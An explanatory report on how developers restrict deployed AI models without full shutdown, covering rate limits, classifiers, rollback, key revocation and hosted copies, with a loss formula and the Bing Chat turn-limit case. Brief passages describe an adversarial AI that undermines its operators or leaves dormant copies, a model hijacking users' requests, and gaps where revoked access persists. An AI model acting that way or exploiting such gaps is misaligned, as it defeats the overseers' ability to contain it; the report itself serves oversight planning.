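# Restricting a deployed AI model without shutting it down

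## How a deployed model is served and where it can be restricted

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people or programs outside the development team can use. If the model proves dangerous or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, the developer can stop running it. The developer can also take smaller measures, such as slowing the model down, refusing it to some customers, disabling a feature, or replacing it with an earlier version. In *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argue that developers need these smaller measures because testing before release will miss dangers. Some appear only when the model interacts with other systems or when people find new ways to misuse it. Others appear months later, when people find ways to get more out of the model than its developer tested.

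The measures work because users reach most commercial models through an API, an interface between programs, instead of running their own copies. Anyone with suitable computers and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model, so developers that want to keep control don't release the weights. Each request sent through the API passes through several pieces of software on its way to the model and back, and nearly all of them can block it.

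### One request, from app to answer

Suppose a travel app runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. When someone asks the app for the best week to visit Lisbon, its server sends the question to Anthropic with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer, in this case the firm that built the app. Anthropic does not learn who typed the question unless the app includes that information.

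The API first checks the key sent with each request. In Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a revoked key produces error 401, and a valid key without permission for the requested resource produces error 403. Anthropic can therefore cut off one customer, or block that customer from one resource, without affecting other customers. A rate limiter then caps the number of requests or the amount of text processed per unit of time. An organisation over its limit gets error 429. Anthropic's client software retries such requests automatically, twice by default, so the user may notice only a delay. A customer that has used up its monthly spending cap gets the same code, but its requests keep failing until access resumes.

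In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, PayPal engineers Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe the gateway that the company's staff and software use to reach more than 100 models from several vendors. The gateway authenticates the caller, reads which model the request names, checks whether the caller may use it, fetches the vendor's credential, and then applies rate and spending limits. The gateway rejects the request if the program that makes these decisions fails, but traffic continues if the program that collects statistics fails. In a benchmark, the gateway's core request path added a median of 4 milliseconds.

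When a new set of policies fails to load, PayPal's gateway keeps the last one that worked. That protects the service, but if a file containing an urgent restriction were faulty, the old permissions would stay in force. The gateway also belongs to a customer, so PayPal can use it to block a model only for its own 12,000 developers.

After the traveller's question passes the gate, it joins the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The travel firm writes these instructions for its app, and a developer does the same for its own chat products. Whoever controls the text can change it without retraining the model. However, these are only instructions, and no separate program forces the model to obey them.

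The model then runs. The developer decides which version the model name in a request selects. The developer can replace the current version with an earlier one, which is called a rollback, or serve no model under that name. The developer can also keep the same version but shorten its context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

Safeguard classifiers are programs separate from the model that check requests or answers and block prohibited ones. Anthropic runs them on every user request to its models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can stop a request before the model produces any output or cut off an answer midway, and the company sets the safeguards separately for each model and policy area, such as cyberattacks or biology. It can therefore restrict one subject while keeping the model available for others.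 Models also decline some requests because of their training, and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks. The distinction matters in an incident because a developer can change a classifier without changing the model's weights.

The biology restriction on Fable 5 is the clearest working example. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help somebody build a biological weapon. Blocked questions went to Opus 5, the fallback model. A fallback model is a less capable or older model that answers when the restricted one is not allowed to. Many questions from doctors and students were diverted needlessly. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier and reported about 85 per cent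 fewer biology diversions in its own tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

Diversion to a fallback model happens automatically in Anthropic's apps, but API customers have to opt in, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. When Anthropic's servers handle the diversion, only a classifier's decision triggers it, so a customer who has hit a rate limit gets the error. If the fallback model is over its own rate limit, the customer gets the refusal. A developer that throttles an older model used as the fallback in a crisis could therefore unintentionally turn diversions from a newer model into refusals.

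The last place to apply restrictions is the model's tools, which are programs it can call on, such as web search or code execution. Some run on the developer's servers, and the developer can switch those off directly. Others run in the customer's own software, and the developer can only restrict those by rejecting requests that declare them. Anthropic's API already does this for compatibility, returning an error when a request to Opus 5.5 declares an older version of the tool for operating a computer's screen and mouse. The same check could be used to disable a tool. However, a model's features can differ depending on who is running the copy. On Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, Opus 5.5 still accepts the older tool.

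### Copies that the developer does not run

AWS offers Claude in two ways. On Bedrock, AWS runs the models itself. AWS's *Data protection* states that AWS keeps a separate account for each model provider in each region, copies the provider's software into it, and gives the provider no access to the account, the logs or customers' prompts. Anthropic therefore cannot monitor or block a suspicious Bedrock user itself. AWS may look for misuse, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated detection of violations of its own terms and the model providers' terms. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the models while AWS handles authentication, access control and billing. Google Cloud offers the same two arrangements, labelled "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed".

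A developer's control over a copy of the model held by someone else depends on their contract. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers require partners who hold weights to carry out any restriction the developer decides on.

App stores, cloud marketplaces, and gateways that resell access to many models may also stand between the developer and the user. These intermediaries can obscure both what the developer sees and what the user gets. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes gateways that can switch models, alter the user's input, or silently drop part of a conversation. A developer that revokes a reseller's key also cuts off everyone who uses the model through that key, including harmless users.

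These restrictions don't apply to published weights. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can run it without a key, rate limit or classifier. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposals for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. PayPal, for example, runs open-weight models on an internal cluster behind the same gateway. It can bar its staff from using those models, but the models' developers cannot.

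Some of these copies could still be restricted, because most large deployments run on cloud providers' machines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these providers could help detect a harmful deployment, identify who is behind it and enforce a shutdown. This would help with large operations but do little about a copy on private hardware.

### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the measures into five categories. The examples below are theirs, and the right-hand column shows where each one falls on the path the traveller's question took.

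| Category | Example | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block people or groups with a record of misuse | Authentication |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Rate limiter |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter out answers that look like malware or viral genomes | Safeguard classifier |
| Use-case restrictions | Forbid high-stakes applications and ban customers who build them | Usage policy, backed by checks on customers |
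| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market | The model itself |

A developer can combine these categories of restriction. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts to its model, users build autonomous agents on it, and some of those agents are found in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company combines a frequency limit with a user restriction by restoring the old limit for everyone except a list of customers, such as emergency services, whose work could not safely stop. Tiered access, which gives different groups different capabilities according to verified identity or purpose, also combines two categories.

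Some of the categories overlap. The paper classes limits on tool use as use-case restrictions and limits on a model's autonomy as capability restrictions, although removing a tool may well do both. Use-case restrictions also differ from the others because they depend on knowing what the customer is doing, which can be hard to tell from a prompt. A prompt about braking distances looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a self-driving car.

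The paper's treatment of rollback is more surprising, because it gives rollback no category of its own. It mentions rollback in passing, as a possible fallback for customers in safety-critical work and as a step that may fail if the earlier version shares the fault. Developers give it far more weight when describing their own controls. In a survey answer reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI named worldwide rollback first among its technical controls and said it had used it on an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, that it could roll back worldwide within 12 hours.

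### Words for stopping a model

In the paper, "shutdown" covers removing the model from the market, cutting power to the servers, destroying the model and its data, and banning redeployment until independent reviewers approve. These differ in who still has the model afterwards and whether anyone can bring it back, so it helps to distinguish five terms.

Suspension halts a service temporarily and leaves everything in place for its return. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall also seeks to retrieve or disable the model where it is already in use. Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a model that users reach only through the developer's API, since nobody outside the developer holds a copy, but they differ once a partner hosts the weights or the public has downloaded them. Regulators give both terms their own legal meanings. A full shutdown ends all operation, for every user and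 on every copy the developer controls. It goes further than withdrawal because a company may keep using a withdrawn model internally; Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its rollback tests had included internal deployments. Deletion destroys the weights and is the only one of these measures meant to be irreversible, although proving that no copy survives is difficult.

### Enforcement, speed and authority

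Anyone choosing among these measures during an incident needs to know whether each one can be enforced, how quickly it takes effect, and who can order it.

Enforcement is strongest where the developer's own server refuses requests. A usage policy can be enforced only when someone detects a breach, and a contract depends on the partner's compliance. Even a restriction that holds perfectly may leave residual harm, which is the share of the harm that continues after the restriction takes effect. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has already obtained and circulated the design of a pathogen. Disabling the user's account doesn't remove that design from circulation, but it may prevent the user from obtaining another.

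Speed here means time to effect, which runs from the decision to restrict until the restriction holds for the users it targets. People easily confuse this with how long a model was on the market. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launch and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but those figures include the time the companies took to notice the problem and decide what to do. O'Brien and colleagues add that neither model had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more to pull models that many products do depend on.

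Small technical details can delay a restriction. Voice calls through PayPal's gateway last up to 30 minutes, and its engineers built the connections to survive software updates, so a block that the system checked only at the start of a call could take half an hour to take full effect. Narrower restrictions take even longer. Anthropic had its broad block on biology ready when Fable 5 launched, then needed several weeks to write and test a narrower one. Lifting a restriction can also be delayed, because a conversation that Anthropic's servers have diverted to a fallback model may stay on that model for about an hour.

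O'Brien and colleagues want each developer to write down in advance who has the authority to make which decisions. In another of their scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts it down under a written plan. Outside the company, a cloud host, an intermediary or a regulator may also have the power to act, each over different copies of the model. If Anthropic were ordered to block a user from Claude, it could do so itself on its own servers, but AWS would have to carry out the block on Bedrock.

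## Choosing a restriction that fits the danger

A developer usually has to choose how to restrict its model before it fully understands what went wrong. The choice depends on whether the danger comes from particular users, one capability, how the model behaves towards everyone, or someone else having the weights. It helps to consider these in that order, because blocking a few accounts disturbs the fewest people, while most of the developer's controls don't affect copies of the weights that others hold.

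### Finding the source of the danger

Suppose a gang uses a model to write scam emails. Almost any customer could do the same, but few want to, so the developer should block the gang's accounts. Filtering out persuasive emails would take a useful ability away from thousands of sales teams and might barely slow the gang. The developer first has to find the accounts, though. In O'Brien and colleagues' invented case of agents that destabilise a small country, the company needs several months to identify the culprits and tighten its controls, and it keeps its reduced cap on prompts in place until then.

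If any customer could do serious damage with the same request, the problem is the model's capability, and the developer can block the subject with a classifier or switch off the tool involved. Banning individual offenders would not solve this, since the next customer could ask the same question. A rate limit may not solve it either, because somebody designing a pathogen may need only one good answer, whereas a cap of ten prompts an hour would hold back a propaganda campaign. O'Brien and colleagues suggest output filters for biological and chemical designs, and frequency limits for harms that grow with volume, such as misinformation.

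Sometimes the users have done nothing wrong. If an update makes a model encourage people to stop taking their medication, the developer needs to change the system prompt, roll the model back or suspend it. Banning users would remove some of the people who noticed the fault and leave it in place for everyone else.

It also matters whether the model is working against the restriction. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately undermines its operators. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly. For an adversarial system, it recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because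 the system may adapt or leave dormant copies elsewhere. The framework covers only catastrophes, and its strongest measures include cutting off power, but the distinction seems useful for smaller incidents too, since a developer can lift a restriction sooner if the model isn't trying to get around it.

If someone has stolen the model's weights, shutting down the developer's own service cuts off paying customers while the thief's copy keeps running. The developer would do better to ask cloud providers to find and stop that copy.

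A leak can nevertheless force a different company to restrict its own model. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use it to write prompt injections, which are inputs meant to make a model ignore its instructions. These get past a second company's filters faster than the company can fix the filters. The company considers limiting access to approved customers, but concludes that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone. It then trains its detection systems against the leaked model and tests its own model before restoring service. A user ban would have failed even if the company had identified every attacker, because anybody with the leaked model could take their place.

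### Weighing speed against thoroughness

Several measures may fit the same danger, and the quickest is often the leakiest. One way to compare them is to add up the losses over a fixed period of H hours from the decision to restrict:

loss = h·t + r·h·(H − t) + c·(H − t)

Here h is the harm per hour before the restriction, t is the time to effect, r is the residual harm as a fraction of h, and c is the hourly loss to legitimate users from the restriction. The first term is the harm done before the restriction takes effect, the second is the harm it fails to prevent after that, and the third is the total loss to legitimate users. Harm and user loss must be in the same unit, so somebody has to decide how much lost service is as bad as one incident.

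In a hypothetical case, a faulty update leads a model to give dangerous medical advice 100 times an hour. The comparison below covers the developer's options over the next three days and, for now, leaves out what users would lose under each one.

| Measure | Time to effect | Residual harm | Incidents in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the system prompt | 1 hour | 40% | 2,940 |
| Roll back | 24 hours | 5% | 2,640 |
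| Patch, then roll back | 1 hour, then 24 hours | 40%, then 5% | 1,260 |
| Shut down | 30 minutes | 0% | 50 |

The patch allows 100 incidents in the first hour and 40 in each of the next 71. The rollback allows 2,400 before it takes effect and 240 afterwards. The patch allows fewer incidents over the first 48 hours (1,980 against 2,520), but the rollback allows fewer over the full 72 (2,640 against 2,940). The developer could also use the patch while engineers prepare the rollback, which would allow fewer than half as many incidents as either measure alone. If the rollback took 12 hours, as Z.ai claims for its own, the combination would allow 840.

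Shutdown is far better than every other option if only incidents are counted. It prevents 1,210 more of them than the patch and rollback together, but it leaves users without the model for 71.5 hours. If the patch and rollback do users no harm, shutdown is the worse choice once the harm to legitimate users from each hour without the model exceeds the harm from about 17 incidents. That is hard to believe of a model that writes birthday poems, but it might be true of one that hospitals rely on.

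The developer could also suspend the model after half an hour and bring back the earlier version at hour 24. There would be 290 incidents, and users would lose 23.5 hours of service. On these numbers, this option is better than both a three-day shutdown and the patch followed by rollback if losing an hour of service is as bad as 5 to 41 incidents. A developer that considers only whether to shut down the model may miss it.

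The formula treats the residual harm as constant, which is optimistic if users are looking for ways round a patch. It also works badly when one event could outweigh all the others. Suppose the faulty model also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of causing a disaster as bad as 10 million ordinary incidents, and that the rollback removes this risk but the patch doesn't. Waiting 24 hours for the rollback adds expected harm equal to 24,000 ordinary incidents, compared with 500 during the half hour before a shutdown. The loss to users that would justify avoiding a shutdown rises from the equivalent of 17 incidents an hour to about 346. If the hourly chance of disaster were ten times smaller, the figure would be about 50, and if it were ten times larger, about 3,300.

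No developer could measure such a small probability from a few days of logs, so the formula's result would depend on a guess. The average of 24,000 extra incidents is also misleading, because the disaster either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome produces that number. It seems better to decide first how much risk of disaster is acceptable, rule out any option that exceeds it, and use the formula to choose among the rest. In this example, suspending the model until the rollback is ready carries the same half hour of risk as a full shutdown.

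### Which of these controls exist

All of this assumes that the developer can carry out the measures. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) listed the feasibility of all five of O'Brien and colleagues' categories as an open question. They also called for ways to shut down a model without badly disrupting the services that depend on it. They noted that even changing a model can prevent researchers from reproducing results obtained with the old one.

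*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) partly answers the question of feasibility. It rates 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, of which six monitor, seven verify and seven enforce, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari based the ratings on a comparison of academic work with documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, mostly as it stood in May 2026. Ansari rated 15 mechanisms "currently deployable", including all seven enforcement mechanisms, such as access control, output filtering, rate limits and an off-switch. Three of the other five are ways of proving to an outsider which model produced an answer.

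However, "currently deployable" means only that at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. It tells us little about how well that technology would work in an emergency. Ansari's evidence for the off-switch includes Anthropic's documented steps for throttling, suspending and terminating customers, but also OpenAI's promise of advance notice before it retires a model, which is close to the opposite of an emergency stop. Ansari doesn't rate rollback separately, but includes it in the off-switch and argues that companies could assemble it from tools they already use to release models.

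To check these ratings, a second person rated only seven of the 20 mechanisms. They agreed with Ansari on five and were one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more heavily and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Changing a single rating would move the higher figure by roughly 0.13. Ansari also searched the vendors' documentation by keyword and did not read all of it; the AWS guide alone is about 4,800 pages. The headline count of 15 is probably a fair description of what the big providers sell, but the kappa adds little support for it.

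Ansari then rates whether each mechanism could stop people with low, medium or high resources in four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the user, and the fine-tuner who retrains it. By these ratings, which nobody independently checked, 13 of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against a state-level user. None is adequate against a state-level deployer.

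The fifteen favourable ratings therefore rest on the assumption that the deployer cooperates by applying its filters and reporting honestly. Most of the mechanisms run on the deployer's own systems, so a deployer that objects can switch them off or, with enough resources, move the model to other servers. That assumption is reasonable when a company wants to contain its own model, but much weaker when a regulator orders a reluctant company to do so.

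Fine-tuners can retrain a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Ansari rates output filtering inadequate against fine-tuners with at least moderate resources, but acknowledges that the score is deliberately harsh. If the fine-tuner doesn't also control the platform, a separate classifier or an account suspension can still work after retraining, because neither depends on the model's weights.

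So most of the basic tools that Reuel and colleagues asked about now exist for models served by large commercial providers. Ansari's work does not answer their question about disruption, because it rates whether a control is available and does not measure what customers lose when a company uses it. That loss is c in the formula, and in the worked example it determines whether shutdown is the best choice.

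### Preparing before an incident

A company can settle some of these questions before anything goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a written plan that names the decision-makers and sets out when an analyst should pass a case up to the head of security and what evidence would trigger a restriction. In their example, someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company would call an emergency meeting, limit the current model to approved safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem.

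More than one person can have the power to restrict a model. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to stop production, and Amazon lets customer service staff remove a defective product from sale. An AI developer could similarly let any engineer on duty impose a temporary rate limit, even if only senior staff could order longer shutdowns. In the worked example, each hour spent looking for someone with authority would add 100 incidents to those the formula counts. Automatic triggers could remove some of that delay, though they have their own problems.

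A customer that loses access may claim that the developer has broken its contract. O'Brien and colleagues propose a clause that explicitly allows these restrictions, along with a requirement that safety-critical customers have a fallback plan. An ambulance service might keep access to the restricted model, move to an earlier one, switch to ordinary software or hand the work to human dispatchers. A good fallback makes a restriction less disruptive and so easier to impose early. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the model's involvement from the start may be safer than relying on a backup.

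The company also needs to preserve its logs, and may have little time to do so. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content. Google keeps prompts for abuse monitoring for 90 days on its standard terms and 60 days for certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos. If OpenAI learnt of an incident six weeks after it began, the earliest records might already be gone. A developer should be able to stop routine deletion as soon as it suspects an incident. Before it patches or rolls back anything, it should also record the model version, the system prompt, the classifier settings and the full exchanges that prompted the concern. Without these records, its engineers may be unable to reproduce the fault, and so unable to check reliably whether the next version still has it.

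## Slowing a model down with rate limits and usage caps

A developer that wants to keep every customer connected during an incident can start by slowing the model down. The large providers already cap how much each customer can use, mainly to share out capacity and to prevent abuse and surprise bills, so they only need to lower those caps.

### How a token bucket works

Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that the company enforces its limits with an algorithm called a token bucket. The tokens in the bucket are permits, not the tokens of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose a customer's bucket holds 10 permits and gains one every six seconds, or 10 a minute. Each request uses one permit.

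1. The customer has been quiet for a while, so the bucket is full.
2. The customer's app sends 12 requests at once. The first 10 pass and empty the bucket, and the server rejects the other two.
3. Six seconds later the bucket gains a permit, and the app retries one of the rejected requests successfully.
4. The app goes quiet again. After another minute the bucket is full and stops gaining permits.

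The size of the bucket sets the largest burst, and the refill rate sets the long-run average. A customer who starts with a full bucket can get 20 requests through in the first minute and 610 in the first hour. If the developer cut the refill rate to one a minute without shrinking the bucket, a burst of 10 could still get through. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, which leaves almost no room for bursts.

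Google resets its daily quotas at midnight Pacific time, so a customer could use one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after, within the per-minute limits. OpenAI counts failed requests towards its per-minute limit, so an app that keeps resending them prolongs its own wait.

### What providers cap, and how much they allow

Anthropic caps requests, input text and output text per minute. On the lowest of its three published tiers, a customer can send Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests a minute and receive up to 400,000 tokens of output. That averages 100 tokens per request, or a short paragraph, so a customer who wants longer answers will reach the output cap before the request cap. On the same tier, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 share a cap of 100,000 output tokens a minute. Anthropic can therefore slow one model without slowing the others.

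The cap on input is looser than it looks, because for most models Anthropic doesn't count text it has cached from an earlier request. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80 per cent of them come from the cache.

OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists further caps on requests per day, images and minutes of audio. OpenAI also sets a monthly usage limit of $100 to $200,000, depending on the customer's tier. Google also limits some customers' spending over any ten minutes, to $10 on its lowest paid tier and $200 on the two above. Customers must have paid $1,000 to reach the top tier at either company, but Google also makes them wait until 30 days after their first payment. The wait is probably the better protection, since a well-funded fraudster may not mind spending $1,000.

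OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how fast usage can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half, which gives staff some time to notice a surge.

These limits are still generous. Ansari reports that Anthropic allowed 50 requests a minute on its lowest tier and 4,000 on its highest. Anthropic's current limits are much higher.

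| | Ansari's figures | Current limits for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier, requests a minute | 50 | 4,000 |
| Highest tier, requests a minute | 4,000 | 13,000 |
| Lowest tier, requests a day | 72,000 | 5,760,000 |
| Lowest-tier accounts needed to match one highest-tier account | 80 | 4 |

A limit of 50 requests a minute still allows 72,000 a day. Anthropic may start new customers on an evaluation tier with lower, unlisted limits and raise them as the customer builds up a history.

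Spending caps seem to make a small account much less useful to an attacker. Anthropic allows $500 a month on its lowest published tier and $200,000 on its highest, so an attacker would need 400 small accounts to match the spending of one large one. A customer on the lowest tier sending 72,000 requests a day would reach the cap on the first day if each request cost more than about 0.7 cents. Someone who can open enough accounts can get round either cap, so both depend on identity checks.

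### How quickly a new limit takes effect

A rate limiter checks each request against a stored limit, so a lower limit can apply from the next request. The developer doesn't need to retrain the model or install anything. Google says that a customer's move from the free tier to the first paid tier typically takes effect instantly, and that later upgrades take up to 10 minutes. Those changes raise limits, but lowering them should take about as long if Google uses the same system. Spending limits may take longer to change. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that changes to them "can take time to apply".

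Work that customers have already submitted can delay the effect much longer. Anthropic lets customers submit large batches of requests for later processing, with up to 200,000 requests in the queue on the lowest published tier and 500,000 on the highest. These batches have separate limits from ordinary requests. A customer restricted to 50 requests a minute would need almost seven days to send 500,000, so a developer that imposed that limit but forgot the queue could let through another week's worth of requests at that rate. Anthropic doesn't specify in *Rate limits* what a lower quota does to jobs already in the queue, so its staff would need to know in advance whether to cancel them separately. OpenAI caps the amount of text in its queue, which includes background requests with completion windows of two or eight hours.

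Agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, can also run for a long time. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* advertises sessions that run for hours and keep their progress if the customer disconnects. Anthropic limits how many sessions a customer can create per minute, but lowering that limit wouldn't stop sessions already running.

Contracts can cause delays too. OpenAI offers large customers reserved capacity, and those who have paid for it may object to getting less. The contract clause that O'Brien and colleagues propose would help here. AWS sets the quotas for each model and region on Bedrock, so Anthropic would have to ask AWS to lower them.

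### Which harms a cap reduces

O'Brien and colleagues offer no measurements to support their view that frequency limits suit high-volume harms, but a limit does cap the number of victims when each one requires new output. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to hold a separate conversation with each target, and each conversation takes 20 requests. With a limit of 50 requests a minute, the fraudster can reach 3,600 people a day, and lowering the limit to 50 an hour reduces that to 60.

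A cap does much less against spam that reuses the same text, because the spammer needs only one convincing email from the model and can send it to a million people with ordinary software. A cap directly slows someone who scrapes a model's answers to train a rival, because they need many answers. But someone who asks the model to write a program that scrapes websites can then run that program as often as they like.

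A cap does little to stop someone who needs answers to only 30 questions to build a weapon. At 50 requests a minute, they can ask them all in 36 seconds. A cap of 10 an hour would stretch this to three hours, which helps only if somebody notices and blocks the account in that time. A cap low enough to prevent the harm by itself would make the model useless to almost everyone else. It would also affect the busiest customers first, and a hospital's software may send far more requests than someone designing a pathogen.

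A cap that does little by itself could make a good safeguard classifier considerably harder to beat, because getting one dangerous answer past the classifier may take many attempts. Suppose the classifier stops all but one in 1,000 attempts. An attacker would need 1,000 attempts on average, which takes 20 minutes at 50 a minute but 100 hours at 10 an hour. An attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer, and any attacker who succeeds could share the prompt with others.

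### When one request leads to many actions

Counting requests can be misleading when a customer runs agents, because an agent might call the model hundreds of times to carry out a single instruction, such as "find the cheapest supplier for each of these parts". Anthropic lets an agent delegate work to subagents, or write a program that runs many agents without the model's direct involvement. If an agent starts eight subagents and each calls the model 50 times, one instruction produces 400 requests. In its documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic warns that running several subagents at once multiplies the amount of text used.

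A cap on API requests would catch that activity and could slow the agents down, whereas a cap on instructions would miss nearly all of it. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario about agents and a small country, the old hourly limit had forced agents to stop several minutes into each hour. But an API cap doesn't cover what an agent's tools do, so one request could produce a script that sends 10,000 emails.

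Counting something closer to the harm may work better. O'Brien and colleagues suggest capping the number of calls a model can make to outside software and the number of users or applications it can serve. Another option is to limit how many agents run at once. *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, from the makers of the agent software OpenClaw, describes a default limit of eight subagents per session, with any others waiting in a queue. But the limit applies separately to each session and to each subagent that starts its own subagents, so eight subagents could run 64 more between them if the user's settings allow it. The limit is also a setting in OpenClaw, so the developer of the underlying model can't rely on it in an incident.

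### Bing Chat's turn limits

In February 2023, Microsoft put a usage cap on its Bing search chatbot, then just over a week old, because it was misbehaving towards ordinary users. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* describes one conversation in which the chatbot called a user an "enemy" and asked the user to stop talking to it, and another in which it described itself as "perfect".

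Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* traced the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. The company believed that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February, Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that Microsoft was considering a limit, and the company introduced one the same day.

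Microsoft's cap on Bing chat allowed five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, so most people probably lost little.

The session cap had most of the effect, because it kept conversations to a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble. The daily cap can't have done much about confusion in long conversations, since a user could still have ten short ones a day. O'Brien and colleagues class session resets as a restriction on capability, because they reduce how much earlier text the model can take into account.

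Many users wanted longer chats back. Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that it had imposed the limits in response to "a handful of cases" of a kind that internal testing would not typically find. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that the company first raised them to six turns a session and 60 a day. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), it raised the daily cap to 100 on 24 February, then allowed 10 turns a session and 120 a day on 8 March. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* later described a test of 20 turns a session and 200 a day, up from 15 and 150. By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

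By mid-March, Microsoft had changed the system and was again allowing sessions long enough to have caused trouble a month earlier. gHacks mentions tags that helped the model keep track of who had said what, but gives no figures on how often the fault came back, so it is hard to tell how much the tags helped. The cap did give Microsoft about a month to work on the problem without taking Bing Chat away from anyone.

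### Limits set by regulators

Microsoft set its own caps, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set theirs. Ansari argues that regulators could use quotas too, because they can adjust how much people can use a model without new infrastructure. But Ansari also compared the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code of practice. All three concern the computing power used to train a model, and none attaches a duty to its use afterwards. A regulator would need to find the authority to impose a rate limit elsewhere.

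An order to slow a model down would also need careful wording. A limit of 50 requests a minute for each account would still allow 72,000 requests a day, and a customer with two accounts could send twice as many. A limit on the model's total output would avoid that problem, but harmless and harmful customers would then compete for the same allowance. The order would also need to cover batch queues and copies run by cloud providers, or some traffic could continue at the old rate.

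## Cutting off some users: key revocation, identity checks and tiered access

A lower rate limit slows every customer it covers, including those who have done nothing wrong. If the developer knows which customers are causing the harm, it can cut off just those customers. It then has to stop them from coming back under another name, which is usually harder.

### How revoking a key works

The developer revokes a key by marking it invalid in the record that the server checks, and requests using the key fail once the server next looks it up.

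Checking the key against a central database on every request slows the service down, so servers may store recent approvals for a few minutes and reuse them. If they store approvals for five minutes, a customer allowed 4,000 requests a minute could send up to 20,000 more after the developer revokes the key.

Some services also exchange the key for a token, a temporary pass that the server can check without looking it up in the database. Revoking the key stops the customer from getting new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire unless the server also checks a list of cancelled tokens.

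A session can outlast both the stored approval and the token if the server checks permission only at the start, as might happen with voice calls on PayPal's gateway. These delays can add up. Suppose a service stores approvals for five minutes, issues one-hour tokens and allows three-hour agent sessions. A customer could get a new token just before the stored approval expired, start a session just before the token expired, and still have an agent running four hours after the developer revoked the key. To stop the agent sooner, staff would have to end the session directly. A developer can measure its own delay by revoking a test key and seeing how long access continues.

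Revoking a key doesn't close the account, so the customer may be able to create another key. This helps if the first key was stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who stole AI keys from the companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stored approvals may keep a revoked key working for a few minutes, but that delay matters little compared with three weeks of misuse.

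### When one key serves thousands of people

If someone asks the Lisbon traveller's app for help with hacking, revoking the app's key would cut off every traveller. To avoid this, an app can attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user without revealing who they are, to each request. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a gateway can pass them on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

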